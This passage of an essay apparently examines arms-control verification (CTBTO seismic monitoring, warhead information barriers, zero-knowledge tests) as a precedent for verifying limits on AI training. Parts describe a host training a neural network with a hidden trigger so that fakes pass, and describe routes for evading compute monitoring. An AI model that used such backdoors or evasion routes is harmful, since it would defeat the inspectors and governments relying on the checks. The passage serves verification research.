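In 2009 the CTBTO asked machine-learning researchers for help with the matching step. One result was NET-VISA, a statistical model whose inventors include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist also known for his warnings about advanced AI. From the stations' detections, the model infers the most likely set of events, each with a time, place, depth and magnitude. It uses Bayes' rule:

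P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The first factor on the right is how plausible a set of events is before anyone looks at the data. Arora and colleagues estimated it from past records, in which about 4.6 events occur per hour, small ones are far more common than large ones, and most happen where earthquakes have happened before. The second factor is how likely the stations would be to record what they did if those events had occurred, given travel times, noise and each station's sensitivity.

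NET-VISA also counts a station's failure to detect an event as evidence against that event. For example, if a station would have had a 90% chance of detecting an event but detected nothing, the event becomes much less plausible. The older program largely ignored stations that had detected nothing. NET-VISA repeatedly proposes events, adjusts them and reassigns detections among them, and it deletes any event whose detections are easier to explain as noise.

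Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on seven days of data that they had not used to build it. The analysts' bulletin for those days contained 832 events. The older program had found 69.7% of them, and NET-VISA found 88.5% without producing more false events. Missed events fell by roughly 60%, from about 252 to about 96.

The analysts' bulletin is an imperfect standard for judging the software, particularly since the analysts started from the older program's list. This probably worked against NET-VISA. When the researchers compared its results with records from regional networks, which have many more stations, they found real events that NET-VISA had detected and the analysts had missed. NET-VISA did have a slight advantage because it could use the auxiliary stations more freely, and it seemed to do worse on very deep events. Those events matter less for test-ban monitoring, since nobody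 can set off a bomb hundreds of kilometres underground.

A more serious worry is that a model trained on earthquakes might overlook a test in a place without earthquakes. The designers reserved one-thousandth of the prior probability for events spread evenly over the globe, so the model treats no location as impossible. The CTBTO later checked North Korea's 2013 test and found that the model's overall score was 821.5, which the unusual location had lowered by only 12.7. A small explosion that few stations recorded would leave less evidence to outweigh that penalty.

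Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA as a second opinion. Once they finish the standard list, they can press a button to see events that only NET-VISA has proposed. In an early trial, NET-VISA proposed 116 additional events from three days of data that analysts had already reviewed. The analysts accepted 42 that had been missed and rejected the other 74. After NET-VISA was introduced, the Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. The gain was much smaller than the 60% might suggest because analysts had already been finding many of the missing events themselves.

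NET-VISA's role may be growing. Shashkin (2025) says its events are added to the automatic lists, though Ali and Alamneh describe NET-VISA as one of the analysts' search tools and recommend integrating it into the automatic process. Newer machine learning methods seem to be at an earlier stage. A panel at the CTBTO's 2025 conference, *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025), asked how these methods could support the organization's work. In *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*, Chi (2025) invited researchers to discuss them in Vienna in May 2026.

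None of this requires an aligned AI. NET-VISA has a fixed job, and analysts can measure how often it is wrong. Omissions are harder to check than false alarms, as they were for Consult, because analysts don't read all the raw data and NET-VISA is now one of the tools they use to look for what the software missed. But seismologists outside the network record many of the same tremors with their own instruments, which provides a check that isn't available for a consultation.

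### Who decides what a signal means

The Reviewed Event Bulletin contains no accusations. Under the treaty, the CTBTO must give every member state all the data, raw and processed, and explain its methods on request. In its 2025 annual report, the CTBTO (2026) describes a programme to ensure that every signatory can analyse the data itself. A government that distrusts the software in Vienna can therefore analyse the data with its own software.

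If the treaty were in force, the software's output could not by itself trigger an inspection or a response to a violation. A government that suspected a test could request an on-site inspection, using evidence from the network, its own satellites and sensors, or both. According to the treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to vote for the inspection within 96 hours. The accuser and the accused could join the discussion but not vote. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request, and the Council would later review their report. The conference of member states could then suspend a violator's treaty rights, recommend collective measures, or take the matter to the UN.

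Without inspections, an ambiguous signal can stay ambiguous. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. A US official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that a station in Kazakhstan belonging to the treaty's network recorded the signal. China called the accusation groundless.

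JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports two statements by the CTBTO's head. On 6 February he said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The CTBTO could not confidently identify their cause. An outside expert gave NPR a similar assessment, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026).

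A more capable AI system might extract a little more from the recording, but it would probably not settle the matter. In Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* (2025), the CTBTO says that final confirmation must come from what inspectors find on the ground. Inspectors cannot go there under the treaty because ratifications are missing, not because trustworthy software is lacking.

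### Three inspections or seven

When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed a yearly number of on-site inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than technical findings, and more inspections also meant more opportunities for spying. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

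Better detection would not have settled the number of inspections. Suppose the sensors leave 100 tremors a year unexplained, and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have a 3% chance of reaching the right one, and seven have a 7% chance. If better software cuts the unexplained tremors to 20, the chances rise to 15% and 35%. Both offers become more valuable, but the software cannot determine whether a 15% risk of exposure would deter the other side, or whether raising that risk to 35% is worth four more visits by possible spies.

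Smaller judgements of the same kind are built into the software. When the CTBTO's engineers decided how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, they counted a false alarm as one-tenth as bad as a missed event. That ratio seems reasonable while analysts review every alarm, but it would be questionable if each alarm led straight to an accusation.

### Who inspects

The test ban gives detection to an international body, which is relatively uncommon in arms control. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) used a database at Uppsala University to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties themselves ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more members, the parties ran 53% of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty ran 26%, and other outside bodies ran 21%. These figures count mechanisms rather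 than inspections and do not measure how well the mechanisms worked.

The precedent for an agreement between the United States and China is therefore that each side inspects the other. This would reduce how much trust in AI the agreement requires. If American analysts use American software to study data that both sides accept as genuine, China does not have to trust the software, although it may dispute the conclusions. Trust becomes a problem again when one side's tool has to work inside the other's facilities, as a device for measuring nuclear warheads does.

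International bodies matter more once someone makes an accusation. Chennery and colleagues found that these bodies ran only 21% of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. A likely reason, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, is that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. Their analysis covers the same 99 mechanisms but counts 33 treaties.

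They also propose that unusual computer use should automatically trigger an inspection under a future AI treaty, because states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. The test-ban treaty relies most on political judgement when states vote on whether to inspect, and this change would remove that vote. People could still judge what the inspectors found, but a faulty or disloyal program could send inspectors into a rival's data centre, or keep them out, without any government deciding to do so. The treaty would therefore depend more on trustworthy software, though less on political courage.

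### Traces that anyone can record

The test ban may be a poor model for AI mainly because an underground explosion sends waves through the earth that a state cannot stop at its border. A state can try to muffle a test or interfere with the monitoring stations it hosts, which it owns and operates. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a US report in 2020 noted that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its sensors. But the disputed signal was recorded in Kazakhstan, and researchers elsewhere did not need China's permission to examine the American claim of a 2020 test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* examined satellite images and found no sign in seismic databases of an event at the test site itself.

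Training an AI model leaves much less for outsiders to record. Daley points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, but an inspector who wants to know what the chips were doing needs records from the operator or from the chips themselves. A rival would have to trust evidence that the suspected violator produced, so proposals for monitoring AI chips focus heavily on making the records hard to forge. Software can also be copied and moved, whereas the site of an underground explosion stays in place during the four days the Council takes to decide whether to inspect it.

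Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector may have to judge what a system could do rather than whether a banned event took place. Methods for judging this would need constant revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies, who could do this work, may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate that could not hire enough such engineers would have a strong reason to give more of the judging to AI.

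## Nuclear warhead inspection: building a measuring device both rivals trust

An inspector can measure a warhead in a bunker only with its owner's help, whereas a seismic station in Kazakhstan can record an explosion in China without China's help. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly avoided this difficulty. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) explains that they limited missiles and bombers and attributed a number of warheads to each, which left most shorter-range weapons outside formal verification. Under a treaty that cut whole stockpiles, inspectors would have to confirm that each object sent for dismantlement was a real warhead, because otherwise a state could destroy fakes and keep the weapons.

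Warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which give off gamma rays and neutrons that vary with the material, its mass and its shape. An inspector could use this radiation to tell a real warhead from a fake, but a rival could use the same data to work out the design. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is another reason for secrecy. It forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire such weapons, and according to Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, the ban logically covers sharing secrets with international inspectors. A machine therefore has to measure the radiation and report only whether the warhead is real.

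### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is hardware and software that reveals the answer while keeping the measurement hidden. Designs differ, but a typical inspection has five steps.

1. The host, meaning the state that owns the object, places it in a sealed container next to a radiation detector.
2. The detector records the energies of the gamma rays. Some devices also count neutrons.
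3. A processor compares the measurements with criteria that both sides have agreed.
4. A filter lets only the result through to a display, usually a green or a red light.
5. The device deletes the measurements.

*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation*, a design paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, puts the detector and the comparison inside the barrier. The display, controls and power supply stay outside, where the operator can reach them.

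The agreed criteria can be attributes or a template. An attribute device checks a few properties, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. Nobody has to store a secret measurement, but a host that knows the threshold can use it to cheat. If a component held 4 kg, the host could withhold almost half of the plutonium and still pass.

A template device compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. It is harder to fool, but someone has to guard the reference data and make sure the reference is genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors take the reference warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit. That warhead is likely to be genuine, because a country that put fakes on its missiles would undermine its own deterrent.

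### Why each side distrusts the device

The host must be sure that the device does not leak the warhead's design, whether through a hidden transmitter or a malfunction. This check is called certification. The inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to turn it green. This check is called authentication.

Each side's check on the device makes the other's harder. According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the device would most likely stay with the host before an inspection, which gives the host a chance to tamper with it. After the inspection, the host has good reason not to let inspectors take the device apart, because it has handled classified data. If the inspectors brought a sealed device of their own, the host would have to worry about what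 was inside. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that nobody had satisfied both sides at once in 30 years of research, and attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics. The devices lack demonstrable trustworthiness. Alignment is not relevant here, because a device that compares a number with a threshold has no aims.

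The yes-or-no display protects the host much better than the inspector. Even if the inspector had rigged the device, its light could reveal only one bit of information per measurement. Engineers would still have to block other routes, such as radio signals and the timing of the result. The inspector has no similar protection, because a green light looks the same whether or not the host has rigged the device.

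### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the problem from 1996 to 2002. Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project, recounts that they considered four levels of ambition. The lowest covered only unclassified material, and the highest followed warheads from when they left their missiles. The parties settled on measuring classified plutonium without trying to prove that it came from a warhead, because identifying warheads would have required trusted templates and raised far greater security concerns. They assumed that a state could change the strategic balance by taking back about 1% of the monitored stock, and they planned their sample sizes accordingly.

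All three parties helped design a device called AVNG. The United States paid for it and a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built it, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *AVNG*. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes its demonstration to American and Russian observers in June 2009. Three lights showed whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons. The operators measured plutonium samples of known composition, and the lights were correct every time. With unclassified samples, they could also use an open mode that displayed the detector data.

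The Americans followed the demonstration by telephone and video from a conference room outside the secure area. To check that the video was not an old recording, they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's footage. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. At one point they chose which sample to measure next.

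These precautions authenticated the video but not the device. The AVNG recognised unclassified containers by grooves in their sides, so a dishonest builder could have programmed it to measure correctly when it found grooves and to show green lights when it found none. On the last day the operators filled in a groove and measured the same sample again in secure mode. The sample weighed only 1 kg and had a ratio of 0.25, so it should have failed two of the three tests, and it did. This is evidence against the device always showing green in secure mode, but a single run cannot rule out a subtler trigger.

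The United States had earlier shown a similar device of its own to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the Russians chose a sample for a repeat measurement and could examine the equipment up close once it had shut down.

Shea blames politics for the end of the initiative. The working group reported in 2002 that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from checking the plutonium, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in the project than their predecessors. Kütt and Glaser are less positive about the technology, partly because they set a higher standard. They consider a device viable only if the host would let it measure classified objects and the inspector would believe the result. The AVNG could not have met that standard in 2002, because the Russian laboratory did not assemble the complete system until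 2009.

### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to find out how a state with nuclear weapons and one without could develop equipment that both trusted. To avoid revealing weapon secrets to Norway, they swapped roles and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In a June 2009 exercise, Norway played Torland, a nuclear power dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British inspectors represented Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons.

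Engineers in each country built one information barrier from a joint design. Hoibraten (2011) lists the features they chose to win both sides' trust, including simplicity, low cost and commercially available parts. The device was also modular, so inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before a measurement, then check the removed part thoroughly (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). After a measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is where a hidden switch would be most useful.

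The device correctly confirmed the material all four times the inspectors used it. They still could not confirm that the object was an Odin bomb, because a green light meant only that the container held the right kind of material. Britain and Norway call this the initialisation problem. Inspectors can follow an object through every stage of dismantlement without establishing what it was at the start. The two sides also only pretended to authenticate the equipment used inside the facility, all of which came from the host.

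A cheaper method worked better. The inspectors mixed glitter into adhesive, applied it to the host's seals and photographed the random pattern. They later compared photographs on their own computers, outside the secure area, to check that nobody had replaced a seal. Even if the host supplied an identical seal, it could not reproduce the glitter pattern. The main problem was that some seals began to peel off the painted walls.

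By 2015 the device could test whether plutonium was weapons-grade, and the team had tried it on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland. The programmers wrote its software in both Ada and assembly language to find out which version was easier to authenticate. People can read Ada fairly easily, but a compiler must translate it for the machine, so an inspector who checks only the Ada version must also trust the compiler. Assembly language is harder to read but much closer to the instructions the processor carries out.

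Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls the device a research tool. The paper distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. A verification system should produce high confidence however little the states trust each other. The inspectors' experience in the 2009 exercise shows how easily people confuse the two, as relations with the hosts grew friendlier although nobody had authenticated the equipment.

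### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser looked for parts that nobody had a reason to rig. Their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working replica, so an inspector can find out what each transistor does. The chip's designers are also unlikely to have hidden a way to defeat warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned.

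The prototype is a template device. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at a typical rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then calculates how far the object differs from the reference:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays from the inspected object in group i, and Tᵢ is the number in the template. If the template has 400 in a group, an object with 440 adds 4 to the total, and an object with 500 adds 25. The object passes if the total stays below a limit the parties have negotiated. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

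Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added. The two sets had clearly distinct scores. But warheads are much more complex than small laboratory sources, and genuine warheads of one type vary with age and manufacture. A score limit loose enough to allow for this variation would also let through better fakes.

The age of the processor does not protect the rest of the device. The Apple IIe needed two new expansion cards, and a host could hide a switch in the commercial power-supply module on one of them. Kütt and Glaser say it would be straightforward to replace that module with separate parts. Inspectors would also need to know that the processor was an unaltered 6502, and they suggest comparing it with the known design under an X-ray microscope. This comparison might miss some sabotage, because researchers have shown that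 a manufacturer can alter a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without changing the layout.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler device, a proof-of-concept circuit built from separate analogue components. The circuit counts only the neutrons in a few energy ranges that are informative about particular isotopes, whereas earlier versions of the technique measured the full spectrum.

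### Comparing warheads without recording them

A device that never records the secret has much less to leak. Glaser, Barak and Goldston developed this idea in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed it from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob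 can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a version that uses neutrons instead of marbles. Its non-electronic detectors contain tiny droplets that can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

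1. The host privately exposes each detector to neutrons until it contains N_max − N_ref bubbles. N_max is the number that the inspection beam would produce with nothing in the way, and N_ref is the number it would produce through the reference warhead.
2. The host presents one set of these preloaded detectors for each object. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object, including the reference.
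3. A neutron beam passes through each object and adds bubbles to the detectors behind it.
4. Both sides count the bubbles. A genuine warhead adds N_ref, which brings every detector to N_max apart from random noise. The inspector sees the same result as if there had been no warhead at all.

A fake adds the wrong number of bubbles unless the host has prepared detectors to match it. But the host doesn't know which detectors the inspector will pair with the fake. The host's best strategy is to make every object except the reference a fake and to prepare matching detectors for each one. This works for certain only if the one genuine set happens to go to the reference. With n objects in total, the host's chance of escaping in one round is at most

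1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β is the highest chance that a mismatch passes unnoticed. For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19%. Repeating the test reduces it further. For one reference and one test item, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In the experiment, Philippe and colleagues used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads, and seven detectors with an N_max of about 1,200 bubbles. They could confirm when a pattern was identical and detect when it had changed significantly. They tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, whereas a real inspection would vary both.

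The secret stays safe only if the host follows the procedure. A host that presents a fake, or prepares a detector badly, reveals some features of the object. This discourages cheating, but it also means that an honest mistake can reveal secret information. The method also doesn't solve the initialisation problem. It shows only that objects match, so a set of identical fakes would pass if the reference were also a fake.

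### When the device is a neural network

Trust in these devices came from simple parts, joint design, random choice among supposedly identical parts, and examination of the spares. Philippe and colleagues, for example, have the inspector choose which detectors to use and take the others home for testing. Random choice is most useful when combined with examination. Suppose a host supplies 20 copies of a device, and the inspector uses one at random and takes the other 19 apart. The inspector has a 95% chance of taking apart a single rigged copy, and is certain to take apart rigged copies if the host has rigged them all. This only helps if the parts are simple enough for the inspector to recognise the rigging.

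Aitkenhead, Owen and Chambers (2012), in *Use of artificial neural networks in measuring characteristics of shielded plutonium*, proposed using a neural network as an information barrier. A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the outputs are right. The researchers trained a small network on 420 simulated gamma-ray spectra. It correctly recognised whether plutonium was present in real spectra, but estimated the material's age poorly. Because the training data were unclassified, both sides could have a copy of the network to test, and the researchers argued that this could make it trusted and transparent.

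Copies of a network are easier to compare than copies of a physical device. Philippe and colleagues' detectors differed in sensitivity by about 4% and needed correction, whereas two governments can check that their copies of a network are identical to the last digit. They can do this without choosing copies at random, and each can test its own copy at home millions of times. But the comparison covers only the file, so the inspector must still make sure that the host's machine runs that file and nothing else. Secure chips in data centres present the same difficulty.

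Taking a network apart reveals much less than taking apart a 6502. An engineer can say what each transistor in a 6502 is for, but training sets a network's weights, and they usually have no separate purpose. Aitkenhead and colleagues' network had two hidden layers of up to 100 units, which implies roughly 34,000 to 160,000 weights, depending on how much of the spectrum it took as input. People can check programs of that size, but an inspector could read every weight and still not know whether some unusual input would turn the light green.

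A host could exploit this by training the network to pass any object whose spectrum contained a particular faint signal, then putting a weak radioactive source in the container with each fake to produce that signal. Ordinary tests would almost never include it. If the signal required specific levels in ten parts of the spectrum, with ten distinguishable levels in each, a random test would contain it about once in ten billion attempts. The grooves on the AVNG's containers created the same weakness, but inspectors knew about the grooves.

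Joint design still works for a small network. The two sides could agree on the training data, the program and the random starting weights, then train the network separately. If their computers did the arithmetic in the same order, the results would match exactly, and any difference would show that something had been changed. A host might try to hide a trigger in the agreed data, but people can inspect 420 spectra. A large language model has too much training data for people to read, and retraining one as a routine check would be extremely expensive. Training can also produce behaviour that neither side intended, even if they agreed on every input.

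The yes-or-no display limits what information can leave the device, so it protects the host even when nobody understands the network behind it. This kind of protection would be much weaker with an AI auditor that reads a rival's records and writes reports, because a report can carry far more hidden information.

The initialisation problem is harder for neural networks. Inspectors could compare a model with an approved reference copy, but they would need a reason to trust that copy. A warhead taken from a deployed missile is a credible reference because a fake would weaken its owner's deterrent. A model that a government uses in its own ministries is a less trustworthy reference, because a secret password that unlocks bad behaviour would not harm a government that keeps the password to itself.

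Warhead inspectors can avoid most of these difficulties by not using a neural network, since sorting gamma rays into 12 groups and calculating a short sum may be enough. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly propose narrow-purpose verification hardware for data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Such hardware could remove a treaty's need for trustworthy AI, but only for rules that a simple device can check.

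## Limits on AI training: what chips, sensors and people can verify

A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model is one of the few AI rules that fairly simple devices might be able to check. Inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, how long they ran and what they were working on, but they wouldn't need to know any model's goals. If people can establish those facts with sensors, sales records and interviews, a treaty could halt the most dangerous AI development without relying on AI. This is probably the strongest case against the claim that governing AI requires trustworthy AI.

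### A draft treaty to halt AI development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic operations, in each training run.

- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
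- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance and monitoring.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP would need neither.

The ban would start slightly below the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but further training of those models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

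Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, and training uses 40% of that capacity. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so each chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day

and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 29 days, and 16 chips would need about five years. Scher and colleagues arrive at 11.7 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16, because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s alone. Owners of anything larger, which would have cost more than about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

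A data centre with 100,000 chips could cross the 10²⁴ threshold in seven hours, or in three on the faster assumptions, which is too quick for any committee to react. But with 2025 methods, the resulting model would be no better than many already in use. A run 1,000 times as large would take the same data centre about four months even on the faster assumptions, which gives people time to notice it, argue about it and respond. Because the threshold is low, inspectors therefore don't have to work as quickly or as accurately.

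The draft also places the burden of proof on the operator. An operator planning a run between the two thresholds must give the treaty's technical body access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. If the technical body decides that nobody can adequately verify what a group of chips is doing, the chips must stay off, and inspectors confirm that they do.

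The governments make the final judgement. Initially, the Executive Council would consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The nuclear test ban is better designed because no single country can block an inspection. But each country would receive everything the technical body learns and could analyse it with its own software, so neither would have to trust the other's software. Either could also respond to credible evidence of a serious breach with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, a military strike.

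### Finding the chips

Most AI chips depend on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the memory market. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. For chips already in use, officials would rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power to data centres, to check that none has secretly become one.

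The drafters' timetable gives priority to the clusters that could finish an illegal training run soonest. Officials would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The drafters assume 100 chips would need 117 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so officials should find most clusters before an illegal run could finish. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take up to two years. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to find them all, which looks optimistic compared with this timetable.

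Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government that spread 100,000 of these chips across 100 ordinary buildings could complete a banned training run in each building in about a month.

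AI could help search the images and sales records, but the search doesn't depend on it. An official can visit any site that software flags, and a rival government can run its own search. The main danger is sites that everyone overlooks, and the best defence against them may be the builders, electricians and engineers who know what is inside.

### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how the operator uses them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the operator's reports of its computing work are true, that the reported work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no unreported work, and that nobody has a large hidden cluster. The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle complete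 all four tasks. Its evidence comes from published research and 18 expert interviews rather than trials, and much of the equipment does not exist yet.

The chips could keep records themselves. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, and that software could sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model. Confidential computing lets an inspector's program examine secret data without revealing it to the inspector. Ordinary software can check a digital signature, so this kind of verification doesn't inherently need a trained model. But the inspector has to trust the chip, which a company in the rival country may have designed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could defeat the protections in current chips, and estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost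 $120 billion.

Network taps would avoid some of this trouble by copying the data that passes between chips, so that inspectors' software could test whether the traffic fits the reported work. Each tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data immediately. Engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to tap the links between individual chips. Nobody has worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared. Baker and colleagues propose tackling this difficult programming problem with conventional software rather than a trained model.

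Analog sensors measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals from outside the chip. They can show that a chip was busy but not what it was computing, so inspectors would also repeat parts of the training. The operator would save snapshots of the model during training, dividing the run into segments. Inspectors would pick some segments at random, repeat them on a secure computer and compare the results. If the operator had faked 5% of the segments, 60 checks would find at least one fake about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. But an operator who joined two different runs together would have to fake only the segment at the join. If there were 1,000 segments, 60 checks would find that one 6% of the time. Inspectors would therefore also need a test quick enough to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

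Inspectors would then use the sensors to check whether the confirmed work accounts for all the chips' activity. At 40% of peak performance, a declared run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 14,500 chip-days. If the operator secretly achieved 50%, the run would take only 11,600, leaving 2,900 chip-days for a hidden run of about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could assume 50%, but then an honest operator working at 40% would appear to be hiding 2,900 chip-days. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators become more efficient, perhaps with payment. Programs could do the calculations without a trained model, but people would still have to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an accusation. Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and reliable estimates of chip efficiency need further development.

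The other three layers depend on people who know about a violation. Whistleblower programmes would invite employees to report violations, while interviews might reveal them through inconsistent answers. To protect informants, employers might have to send many employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not reveal who had talked. During these visits, employees could also check parts of their employer's declarations. National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and hacking.

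These methods depend more on institutions than on new technology, and people interpret the results. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Large AI projects have many potential informants. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Still, a determined government could pick a small, loyal team and keep its members under surveillance.

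None of the six layers strictly requires a trained model. Baker and colleagues assume in most of their technical analysis that inspectors will use tests written fully in advance, in case neither human nor AI auditors are available. They mention AI auditors that could devise new tests as they go and then have their memories wiped, but say it is unclear when such systems will be reliable enough.

The six layers are an imperfect fit for the draft treaty because Baker and colleagues want to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months, and the treaty's limit is lower than that. For example, 3,000 chips running for 60 days would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit. A smaller violation could fall within the sensors' margin of error, or involve so few people that nobody reveals it. Inspectors would therefore need more precise tools to enforce the 10²⁴ limit than to detect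 a very large secret project.

### What existing hardware can do

Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about the hardware. They judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms improve rapidly.

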